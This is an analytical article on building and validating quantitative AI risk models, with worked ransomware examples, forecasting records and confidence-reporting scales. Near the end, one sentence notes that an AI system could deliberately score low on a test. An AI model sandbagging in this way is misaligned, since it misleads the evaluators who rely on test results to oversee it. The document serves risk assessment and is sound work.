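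The 30% is also invented. An analyst could choose a real figure by looking at how often, and by how much, scores have risen when testers tried again with better tools or more attempts.

### Common parents and copulas

Under-elicitation is one of several possible common causes. An AI system that writes malware well is probably also good at helping malware evade detection, and a skilled gang is likely to do better at every step. The analyst can represent a known cause as a common parent node, or use a copula if the factors move together for reasons nobody can identify.

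A copula keeps the distribution of each factor separate from the way the factors vary together. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies the method to processes in which AI takes over some of the stages. It rests on a theorem by the mathematician Abe Sklar, which for two factors is

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁(x) is the probability that the first factor is no greater than x, and F₂(y) is the same for the second factor and y. F(x, y) is the probability that both are true. The copula, C, is the function that gives F(x, y) from F₁(x) and F₂(y). In a simulation, the computer draws a pair of linked percentiles from C, such as the 90th and the 85th, and looks up the value at each percentile in that factor's own distribution.

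The choice of copula matters most for extreme outcomes. If two factors are independent, both will be in their top 5% in 0.25% of simulated cases. With a Gaussian copula, which is based on the bell curve, and a correlation of 0.5, this happens in 1.2% of cases. A t copula with the same correlation makes joint extremes even more common. A Gumbel copula links high values more strongly than low ones, and a Clayton copula does the reverse. A Gaussian copula would therefore give a lower estimate than a t copula of the chance that everything goes badly at once, even if both fit ordinary cases equally well.

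*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to AI services, points out that there are too few records of AI catastrophes to estimate how likely extreme losses are to occur together. According to the paper, the only option is to borrow figures from similar events, such as cloud outages and faults in widely used software.

The number of parameters also grows quickly. Each pair of factors may need its own correlation, and n factors form n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues think the usual assumption of independence is rarely justified, but they warn that the added parameters may be too uncertain to be worth including.

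Modelling dependence through a common parent often takes fewer numbers than specifying every correlation. The six factors in the ransomware example have 15 pairwise correlations, while a single yes-or-no parent needs seven numbers for its own probability and its effect on each factor. It needs fewer because it assumes that this one cause explains all the dependence. Touzet and colleagues caution that the arrows in a Bayesian network are strong assumptions which are hard to validate. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of the SaferAI cyber models for simplicity, but those models still capture some dependence because factors that rely on the same benchmark rise and fall with its score.

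### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the result. The simplest method is to vary one input across its range while holding the others fixed. The uncertainty factors in the table below are invented, but their pattern follows SaferAI's experience that experts disagree more about quantities than about probabilities.

| Risk factor | Uncertainty factor | Yearly damage if only this factor varies | Share of total uncertainty |
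|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 4 | $10 million to $156 million | 47% |
| Damage per success | 3 | $13 million to $117 million | 29% |
| Attempts per attacker | 2 | $19 million to $78 million | 12% |
| Each of the three steps | 1.5 | $26 million to $58 million | 4% |

The last column gives each factor's share of the variance on the logarithmic scale, assuming independent errors. The combined errors give the total an uncertainty factor of 7.6. Knowing all three step probabilities exactly would reduce this only to 6.7, while reducing the uncertainty about the number of attackers from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2 would reduce it to 5.1. Better hacking tests mostly improve the estimates of the step probabilities, so in this example they would reduce the total's uncertainty less than better intelligence on criminal gangs would.

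Varying one input at a time can't show the effect of an error that several inputs share. If an estimate is the product of six inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2, this method changes the estimate by at most a factor of 2, but an error shared by all six could change it by a factor of more than 50.

Murray and colleagues use Borgonovo's delta, a measure that compares whole distributions. The analyst fixes one factor at a single value, calculates how much of the probability in the distribution of total damage moves, and averages this over the factor's possible values. A delta of 0 means that learning the factor's value would not change the distribution, and a delta near 1 means that learning it would change the distribution almost completely.

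For example, suppose damage is $10 million, and two independent factors each have a 50% chance of doubling it. The total is $10 million with a probability of 25%, $20 million with 50%, and $40 million with 25%. If the analyst learns that the first factor does not double the damage, the $40 million outcome is ruled out and the probability of $10 million rises to 50%. This moves 25% of the probability, and the same amount moves if the factor does double the damage, so the first factor's delta is 0.25.

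Murray and colleagues conclude that all four kinds of risk factor in the SaferAI cyber models contribute to a similar extent to the uncertainty about total damage, so knowing any one of them would leave much of that uncertainty in place. However, they calculated the deltas separately for each level of AI capability, with the benchmark scores fixed, so the comparison does not include errors in the scores themselves, such as those caused by under-elicitation.

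Shapley attribution, used earlier to divide the increase from AI among the factors, serves a different purpose. In dollars, a factor's contribution depends on the order in which the analyst changes the factors. The higher chance of locking the files adds $5 million if it is changed first and $13 million if it is changed last. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders (720 for six factors). On the logarithmic scale used for the SaferAI cyber models, the order makes no difference, and the higher chance of locking the files accounts for 30% of the increase.

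Murray and colleagues also applied the method to individual attack steps. Five steps tended to contribute most to the higher chance of success: breaking in, running malicious code, gaining higher access rights, spreading through the network, and causing the final damage. But the pattern was inconsistent. Breaking in was one of the most important steps in many scenarios, but in others its estimated chance of success fell, possibly because the language model's ranges were narrower.

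A factor can contribute little to the estimated increase caused by AI but a lot to the uncertainty in that estimate. In the invented example, the number of attackers accounts for 13% of the increase and 47% of the uncertainty. A company would use the shares of the increase to decide what to defend, while a researcher would use the shares of the uncertainty to decide what to study.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using both kinds of analysis to check quality. If the total hardly changes when a factor changes, an error in that factor matters less. If the ranking of factors stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the risk model is at least internally coherent, although it could still be wrong about the world.

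### Choosing which assessment to improve

The largest source of uncertainty is not always the best one to study, because the answer may cost too much or may not change what anyone does. The value of information takes this into account. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the amount by which a piece of information could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it in the best possible way:

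value of information = expected loss if deciding now − expected loss if deciding after the result

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require a safeguard that costs $45 million a year and would prevent all the damage that AI adds in the ransomware example. That added damage is $28.9 million if the tests were right and $65.9 million if they were not. With the 30% chance of under-elicitation, the average is $40 million. The regulator, deciding now, would not require the safeguard because it costs more than the average damage it would prevent.

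The regulator could first pay for a retest that would show for certain whether the original tests missed something. There is a 30% chance that they did, in which case the regulator would require the safeguard and save $20.9 million. The retest is therefore worth up to 0.3 × $20.9 million, or about $6.3 million.

Alternatively, the regulator could pay for a larger test of the same kind to reduce random error in one score. Suppose the chance of locking the files under the original test conditions is equally likely to be 0.24 or 0.36, and the larger test would show which. Allowing for possible under-elicitation, the added damage would average $30 million in the first case and $50 million in the second. Only the second result would change the decision, and the change would save $5 million. Since that result has a 50% chance of occurring, the larger test is worth up to $2.5 million.

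The retest is a better choice than the larger test if they cost the same. It would still be better if it detected under-elicitation only 60% of the time, though its value would fall to $3.8 million. If the safeguard cost $55 million, the larger test would be worth nothing, because neither of its results would justify the safeguard, but a perfect retest would still be worth $3.3 million.

In practice, a regulator rarely has all these numbers. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examine how European Union regulators could weigh a test's information against its burden on the developer. They doubt that a single measure can capture how informative a test is, and suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying.

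Three tests of how well AI systems find and exploit software flaws differ in cost, realism and reliability. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run and shows the AI system the parts of the program that contain planted flaws. A system that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could carry one out, because real attackers get no such help. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, which makes its results more reliable, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

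This sequence is vulnerable to under-elicitation. If a system fails the cheap test because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time, testing stops before a better test can reveal the mistake. A regulator using this sequence would therefore need to put enough effort into the cheapest test for a failure to be credible.

### Errors in the structure

All these calculations assume that the risk equation is correct. Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which comes from limited data, from approximation error, which comes from a wrong or oversimplified description of the world. More data reduces only estimation error. If the equation omits something important, even perfect ranges for its inputs will give the wrong range for the total.

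One such omission is the effect of profit on the number of attacks, which Fabien raised in the exchange with Krys. In the ransomware example, AI makes each attempt 2.25 times as likely to succeed. If ransoms rise in line with damage, each ransom is also 1.2 times as large, so the average revenue per attempt grows 2.7-fold. If the number of attackers grew in the same proportion, there would be 270 instead of 120, and the damage would be $87.5 million a year instead of $38.9 million. Even an uncertainty factor of 2 around the original 120 attackers gives a range of 60 to 240, which does not include 270.

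A standard Bayesian network cannot represent this loop directly, because its arrows may not lead back to where they started. The analyst could use a separate set of variables for each year, so that profits in one year influence the number of attackers in the next. Jackson and colleagues also mention simulations in which many attackers and defenders respond to one another. Both approaches need additional parameters for which there is little data, such as how quickly criminals react to profits. The alternative is to keep the risk model simple and revise it often, but experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

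Defences also change. Murray and colleagues leave new ones out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be reasonable for a one-year estimate, but less so over longer periods. They also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to AI, and suggest relaxing this by adding a factor for the chance of gaining access. In the invented example, if only a quarter of the attackers gained access, those attackers were otherwise like the rest, and the others attacked as before, the damage would be about $17 million a year. Slightly more than half of it would come from attacks with AI.

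The calculation treats each step of an attack as either succeeding or failing, so it cannot represent an attacker who gets in but leaves traces that make later steps harder. Entirely new attacks are a bigger problem. If amateurs have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The analyst then has to estimate the number of attackers without a historical rate.

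### When a total is a lower bound

Adding up the risk from a few scenarios leaves out all the others. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore produce only lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can help identify important attack routes or compare precautions, but it cannot show that an AI system is safe enough to release, which would require an upper bound.

The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. Suppose these scenarios cover 40% of the real damage, but assuming fixed defences and unrestricted access makes their estimates three times too high. The total would then be 1.2 times the real damage, even though it leaves out the scenarios that cause the other 60%.

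Overlapping scenarios can also inflate a total. One of the nine SaferAI scenarios concerns criminals who steal and resell login details, and its damage includes losses from ransomware attacks by the buyers. An analyst who added it to a scenario covering all ransomware would count some losses twice. Even perfect estimates of non-overlapping scenarios do not guarantee a lower bound on total uplift, because AI may help defenders more than attackers in some of the missing scenarios.

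### Why more detail can make an estimate worse

Analysts could respond to these omissions by adding more steps and links. This would make the description more realistic, but each new factor adds error. Suppose an expert can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds to within a factor of 2. Splitting the attack into steps gives a more precise result only if the combined error from all the steps is less than a factor of 2.

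| Number of steps | Largest uncertainty factor per step, independent errors | Largest uncertainty factor per step, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 1.26 | 1.08 |

SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against small companies has nine steps that can fail. To keep the final estimate within a factor of two, an expert would have to know the chance of success at each step to within about 26% if the errors are independent, or about 8% if they are shared. Few experts could claim such accuracy for crimes that leave incomplete records.

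Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical that current data justifies more complex risk models, and warned that such models could give a false sense of accuracy. Splitting an attack into steps can still be worthwhile if an expert knows some steps much better than the whole attack. An analyst could also estimate the attack's overall chance of success directly and use the steps only to break down the effect of AI.

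### Several rival risk models

Since no single structure is clearly right, Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. The table below does this for the ransomware example. It also shows the damage with each of two precautions on its own. Faster detection halves the chance that the attackers lock the files, and stricter login checks reduce the chance of a break-in by a quarter.

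| Assumption | Yearly damage with AI | With faster detection | With stricter login checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and defenders do not react | $38.9 million | $19.4 million | $29.2 million |
| The number of attackers follows revenue per attempt | $87.5 million | $21.9 million | $49.2 million |
| Defenders bring break-ins back to the baseline rate | $32.4 million | $16.2 million | $24.3 million |

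The damage estimates differ by a factor of 2.7, but under all three assumptions faster detection prevents more damage than stricter login checks. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on a ranking can matter more for a decision than agreement on the exact damage.

A ranking of precautions is not enough to decide whether an expensive one is worthwhile. Faster detection prevents $65.6 million of damage a year if attackers follow revenue, but only $19.4 million or $16.2 million under the other two assumptions. If it costs $30 million, it is worthwhile only under the first assumption. Weighting the three risk models equally gives an average benefit of $33.8 million, which would justify the precaution even though it costs more than it saves in two of them.

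The weights therefore need a justification. Weather forecasters use Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted past weather well. AI risk models have no comparable record, so for now their weights would be another expert judgement. Showing each model's result as well as the average at least lets a decision-maker see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

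Using competing risk models also gives little protection against an error that they share. All three rows use step probabilities from the same tests. If the tests made each probability a fifth too low, the true damage would be 1.95 times the estimate in the first row and 3.8 times in the second, where higher revenue would also attract more criminals. In the third row it would be 1.6 times the estimate, because defenders would still keep break-ins at the baseline rate. Averaging the three estimates would not remove the error, because all three would be too low.

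## Checking risk forecasts against outcomes

Comparing risk models' forecasts with outcomes can reveal an error that all the models share, which comparing the models with each other cannot. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, because a single outcome is rarely strong evidence. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and this was the one case in five.

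### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events to which they give a 20% chance will happen. But someone can be well calibrated and still say little of use, for example by always quoting the long-run average. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

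Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Suppose three forecasters consider the same ten possible cyber incidents, five of which then happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 happen | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five, 20% for the others | 4 of the first five and 1 of the others happen | 0.16 |
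| Clara | 99% for Ben's first five, 1% for the others | The same | 0.20 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful. Clara separated the incidents exactly as Ben did, but she scores worse because she was too confident about the two that turned out unexpectedly.

This kind of scoring fails for very rare events. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100. The first estimate implies a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 90% chance. Ten such years would therefore favour the first estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout. In the meantime, both analysts would have Brier scores very close to zero.

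The AI systems behind the Forecasting Research Institute's risk dashboard estimate a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030. If no catastrophe happens, that will be only weak evidence that their forecast was better than one of 5%. Researchers who want to judge forecasters' accuracy within a few years have to ask them about more common events.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the platform Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. About 70% of the final forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. But their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus (higher is better). Prieto also found that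 forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. Its 169 participants, a mix of specialists and superforecasters, discussed risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. These three errors may reflect a single mistake, since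 anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all three wrong.

In the 2025 survey on biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated the epidemic risk in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test by early 2026. Most participants did not expect such a result until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had achieved it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

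The participants were partly wrong about what AI could already do, as well as about what it would do later. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. An AI system released in February 2024 had already beaten the median virologist.

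Read literally, the survey implies that the median expert's estimate should have risen fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, once o3 passed the test. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people after August 2025 about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%. This shows that a conditional forecast may be a poor guide to what a panel will believe once the condition is met. Because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, they don't show that any individual failed to update as they had forecast. Neither survey shows whether 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the truth.

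### Predicting an uplift study

The same 77 people also forecast what share of novices would complete all three core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, before the result was known. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | With AI |
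|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

For the whole panel, chance could explain the gap between forecast and outcome in the first column, but not in the second. With 76 people in the internet group, Wilson's formula gives a 95% range of about 3% to 14%, which includes the forecast of 12%. For the 77 people with AI, the range is about 2% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. The superforecasters came closest, but Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

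Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate how well AI systems do on tests and, in this one trial, overestimated how well people do when using them. In a risk estimate that depends on forecasts of both, these errors would partly cancel out. The SaferAI cyber models start from measured scores, so only overestimates of the users would affect their estimates for existing AI systems. If cybersecurity experts share the biologists' tendency, those estimates are too high, but one laboratory trial with novices is weak evidence that they do.

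Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates also moved closer together. However, participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result, so some may simply have followed the group.

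The panel has made further predictions that researchers can score if anyone repeats the trial. The median forecast for the group with AI is 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Partial checks

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop at which 22 experts discussed how to build and check AI risk models. Insurers can test a flood damage model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The participants did not agree on a sufficient standard of proof, but they suggested checking parts of a risk model, which researchers have begun to try.

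An analyst can backtest a risk model by giving it only the data available up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what followed. This could expose a bad baseline, but it is a weak test of uplift estimates because criminals made little use of AI in the years with the best records. The records may also be too vague to show that a forecast was wrong. For instance, the FBI's figures on AI-enabled investment fraud in 2025 would be consistent with a forecast of either $1 billion or $6 billion in losses.

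Backtesting is even less reliable when an AI system supplies the estimates, because the system's training data may include the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI systems beat superforecasters. Questions about the future avoid this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that on ForecastBench, which uses such questions, an AI system now outranks superforecasters even on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions have been resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but a record on short-term questions is weak support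 for a forecast about 2050.

Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions for uplift studies in cybersecurity before the results are in. They expect this to be the least noisy check available to them, because random assignment separates the effect of AI from other changes. The results would show whether the experts had correctly judged how much AI helps the participants, but accurate predictions would not show that they also understand criminals.

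**Testing one step.** A study of a single attack step can replace an expert's guess with a measurement. If the invented ransomware example uses 0.3 as the chance of locking the files with AI's help, and a realistic trial finds 0.45, the damage estimate rises by half. But no trial can measure the number of attackers, which contributed far more uncertainty in the earlier sensitivity analysis than the three steps together. Some steps can't be tested realistically either. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of a leading state's best hackers attacking an espionage target.

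SaferAI tested its review process by altering three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, along with the written reasons for them. It then sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who knew that some values might be false but not which ones.

| Step | SaferAI's estimate | Planted value | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
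| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

The expert objected to all three planted errors, each time in the right direction. A check of the total might have missed them, because they partly cancel and together lower the estimated chance of a successful attack by only 39%.

The test involved a single expert who had been warned to look for mistakes. The published log covers only the altered steps, so readers cannot tell how many unaltered values he also disputed. Someone who objected to three values at random would pick the three altered ones once in 220 tries, but someone who objected to six at random would include all three 9% of the time. More importantly, the experiment measured whether the expert agreed with SaferAI, not whether either of them was right. SaferAI had marked the source material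 for all three steps as weak.

When Murray and colleagues gave their language model the same AI systems' scores on two different benchmarks, its uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. They acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong, so this agreement does not show that the estimates are accurate.

### A prediction about ransomware

In one of SaferAI's forecasts, Murray and colleagues predict a substantial increase in double-extortion attacks per gang once AI systems saturate BountyBench. In these attacks, criminals steal and encrypt a victim's files, then threaten to publish them. The increase should be large enough for companies that track cyber threats to notice. In the scenario with small companies, the human experts' median estimate was twice the baseline number of attempts per gang.

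The condition was far from met when the team made its calculations. In October 2025, the best published BountyBench score was 12.5%. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but a high score for the best system would not mean that criminals could use that system. Murray and colleagues therefore advise tracking the best open-weight systems, which anyone can download, separately from those that companies keep under their control.

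Counting the attacks is also difficult. Many gangs use public websites to name victims who refuse to pay, and analysts can count the names. Suppose 30% of victims pay quietly and the gangs name the rest. If the share who pay falls to 20%, the number of named victims rises by 14% even if the number of attacks stays the same. Attacks per gang can also fall when the total doesn't. If police break up a gang and its members form two smaller ones that split the work evenly, each new gang carries out half as many attacks as the old one did.

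Even an accurate count of attacks would not show why the number changed. AI systems and ransomware both change constantly, so a rise in attacks after a new benchmark result could also come from higher ransoms, weaker policing or a newly discovered flaw in popular software. A change in criminals' tactics could also hide a real effect of AI. If more gangs follow Cl0p in stealing files without encrypting them, double extortion could decline even while AI makes gangs more productive.

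If the risk model predicts that AI will greatly increase double extortion but hardly affect some other crime, and both crimes become twice as common, AI is a less likely explanation for the rise in double extortion. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon see enough attacks that they might also notice a change in one step of an attack, such as breaking in.

If attacks did not increase, SaferAI could reply that its risk models assume unrestricted access to AI and no new defences, and that one of these assumptions did not hold. That might well be true, but it would make the prediction hard to refute. SaferAI could make the prediction stricter by specifying a data source, a period and a number. For instance, it could predict that a particular tracker will record at least 50% more double-extortion attacks per active gang in the year after an open-weight system solves 90% of BountyBench's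 tasks.

### The later history of the Reactor Safety Study

WASH-1400, the 1975 study of US nuclear plants, is the best-known precedent for using an unvalidated risk model. Critics attacked its methods and said it overstated the certainty of its results. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study's uncertainty ranges were much too narrow, and said it could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The group still recommended wider use of the method. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

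Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water, and about half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, minor faults and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident followed this pattern.

The accident also provided a first, crude test of the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. US commercial reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2.5%. One melt in 500 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one per 20,000 reactor-years to one per 90. The estimate was therefore probably too low, but one accident was not enough to determine by how much.

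Official support for the method grew after the accident. In 1988, the Commission asked operators to examine every plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely. By then, critics could argue about particular assumptions because analysts had been forced to write them down.

Murray and colleagues appeal to this history when they say that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their safety practices. That history supports publishing early estimates and using them to look for neglected dangers, since WASH-1400 was most useful for comparing the importance of different failures. It gives little support for relying on estimates of total risk, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to do.

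The analogy is also weaker for AI in two respects. The reactor team could base its ranking of failures on records of real pumps and valves, whereas most of SaferAI's uplift estimates come from a language model, and the ranking of attack steps varied between scenarios. Reactors also changed slowly enough for engineers to spend 20 years correcting the method, but an AI risk model may be out of date before critics have finished reviewing it.

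Supporters of quantitative risk modelling can answer that decisions about AI will be made before the models are validated. A company that releases an AI system without an explicit estimate still relies on someone's view of the risk, and outsiders are less likely to find mistakes in that view. This is a good reason to write the estimate down, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

### When to update a risk model

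The workshop participants did not agree on how often analysts should update a risk model, but most thought analysts should do so when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. Jackson and colleagues list four plausible triggers: the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, a new assessment result, and the failure of a central assumption. With a fixed yearly review, analysts could miss months of rapid change or spend money rechecking estimates when nothing important had happened.

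Analysts need a list of their assumptions to notice when one has failed. The participants proposed recording the assumptions behind every risk factor, with the evidence for each and the degree of confidence in it. Analysts could then compare the list with threat reports, incident databases and developers' logs of how criminals use their AI systems. Outside analysts might not learn that an assumption had become false, because those logs belong to the developers.

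For the SaferAI cyber models, such a list would include the assumption that ransomware gangs encrypt files as well as stealing them. Cl0p's change of method would be a reason to review the ransomware scenarios even if no new AI system had appeared. If more gangs stopped encrypting files, analysts would have to remove a step from the attack and re-estimate the damage, since most of the cost in the small-company scenario comes from recovery rather than the ransom.

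## How to report confidence in a risk estimate

A list of assumptions helps the analysts who maintain a risk model, but the people who act on its results may read only a sentence or two. They need the range around an estimate and the strength of the evidence behind both the estimate and the range, but a statement such as "the yearly risk is 1%" leaves these out.

### Two estimates of 1%

Suppose an insurer's records cover 5,000 companies for one year, and 50 of those companies suffered a particular type of attack. The rate is 1%, with a 95% range from 0.8% to 1.3%. An analyst has no records for a new type of AI-assisted attack, so she asks five experts for the yearly chance that it hits a given company. They answer 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and the median is also 1%.

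Either attack would cost the company $10 million, and in each case a precaution costing $150,000 a year would prevent it.

| | Insurance records | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1% | 1% |
| Range | 0.8% to 1.3% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Expected yearly loss across the range | $76,000 to $132,000 | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Average expected loss | $100,000 | $288,000 |

The company should decline the first precaution, which costs more than the expected loss at every estimate in the range. More data would hardly ever change that decision. If the company trusts the five experts equally, it should buy the second precaution, because their estimates average 2.9%, although the median is 1%.

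If the company could find out which expert was right about the second attack, it would buy the precaution only when the answer was 3% or 10%. Its average yearly cost would fall from $150,000 to $88,000, so the information is worth up to $62,000 a year.

New evidence would also change the two estimates by different amounts. One more attack in the insurer's records would raise the first from 1% to 1.02%. If the company suffered the new type of attack within a year, the average of the experts' answers, reweighted by how well each had predicted the attack, would rise from 2.9% to 7.6%.

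Weak evidence can produce a narrow range. If five experts had all read the same report, they might all answer between 0.8% and 1.3%. Similarly, SaferAI's five simulated experts agreed closely because all five were the same AI system. A report of a risk estimate therefore has to describe the strength of the evidence separately from the range.

### Scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for how likely something is and another for how confident its authors are in a finding. US intelligence analysts make the same distinction under *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Both organisations attach percentages to their words for likelihood, but the percentages differ.

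| IPCC term | IPCC range | ODNI term | ODNI range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

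Intelligence analysts call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while climate scientists using the IPCC's scale call it "unlikely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an "unlikely" event could have a chance of 30% or 0.1%. An AI developer that borrows these words therefore has to say whose definitions it uses.

Neither the IPCC scale nor the intelligence scale was designed for rare catastrophes. The AI systems behind the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.01% for the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The second figure is 47 times the first, but both are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale, and the intelligence scale has no term for either.

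Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that rise in steps of ten, which would separate the two. They compare the approach to probability bounds analysis, an established method that uses intervals instead of single values. As before, using bands loses the detail within each one.

The IPCC asks its authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between sources as low, medium or high. They combine these judgements into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The IPCC normally expects them to have high or very high confidence in any likelihood they give. Few estimates of AI risk would meet that standard. Agreement is also a less reliable sign of quality when most of the experts rely on the same few benchmarks.

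ODNI has no formula for confidence, which may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. According to the National Intelligence University, criteria for confidence levels mainly concern source quality, but some also include the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. Deception is also relevant to AI, because an AI system could deliberately score low on a test.

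The directive's simplest and most useful rule is that analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that sentences combining the two had confused senior readers. "We have low confidence that an attack is very unlikely" could mean that an attack is quite likely, or that nobody has looked into it properly. Two sentences avoid the problem: "An attack this year is very unlikely. Confidence in this judgement is low, because it relies on a single benchmark."

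Analysts should also name the indicators that would change their judgement and explain how that judgement differs from what they published before. Both are necessary for AI risk estimates because a new AI system can make the previous estimate obsolete within months.

### Strength of knowledge

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend that assessors rate the knowledge behind each statement of uncertainty as strong, moderate or weak. Their paper, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, applies risk science, the general study of how to assess and communicate risk, to AI tools that screen job applicants.

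The criteria come from the risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven. In their usual form, the criteria are that the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and the phenomenon is well understood. A clear failure on any of these makes the knowledge weak. The SaferAI estimate for ransomware against small companies would fail at least two, because there is hardly any data linking benchmark scores to crime and the experts disagreed widely about the number of gangs.

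Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment with little data can be better work than a careless one with a lot. A "weak" rating is therefore not a criticism of the assessors. AI developers who took it as one might leave out the topics they know least about to avoid the label.

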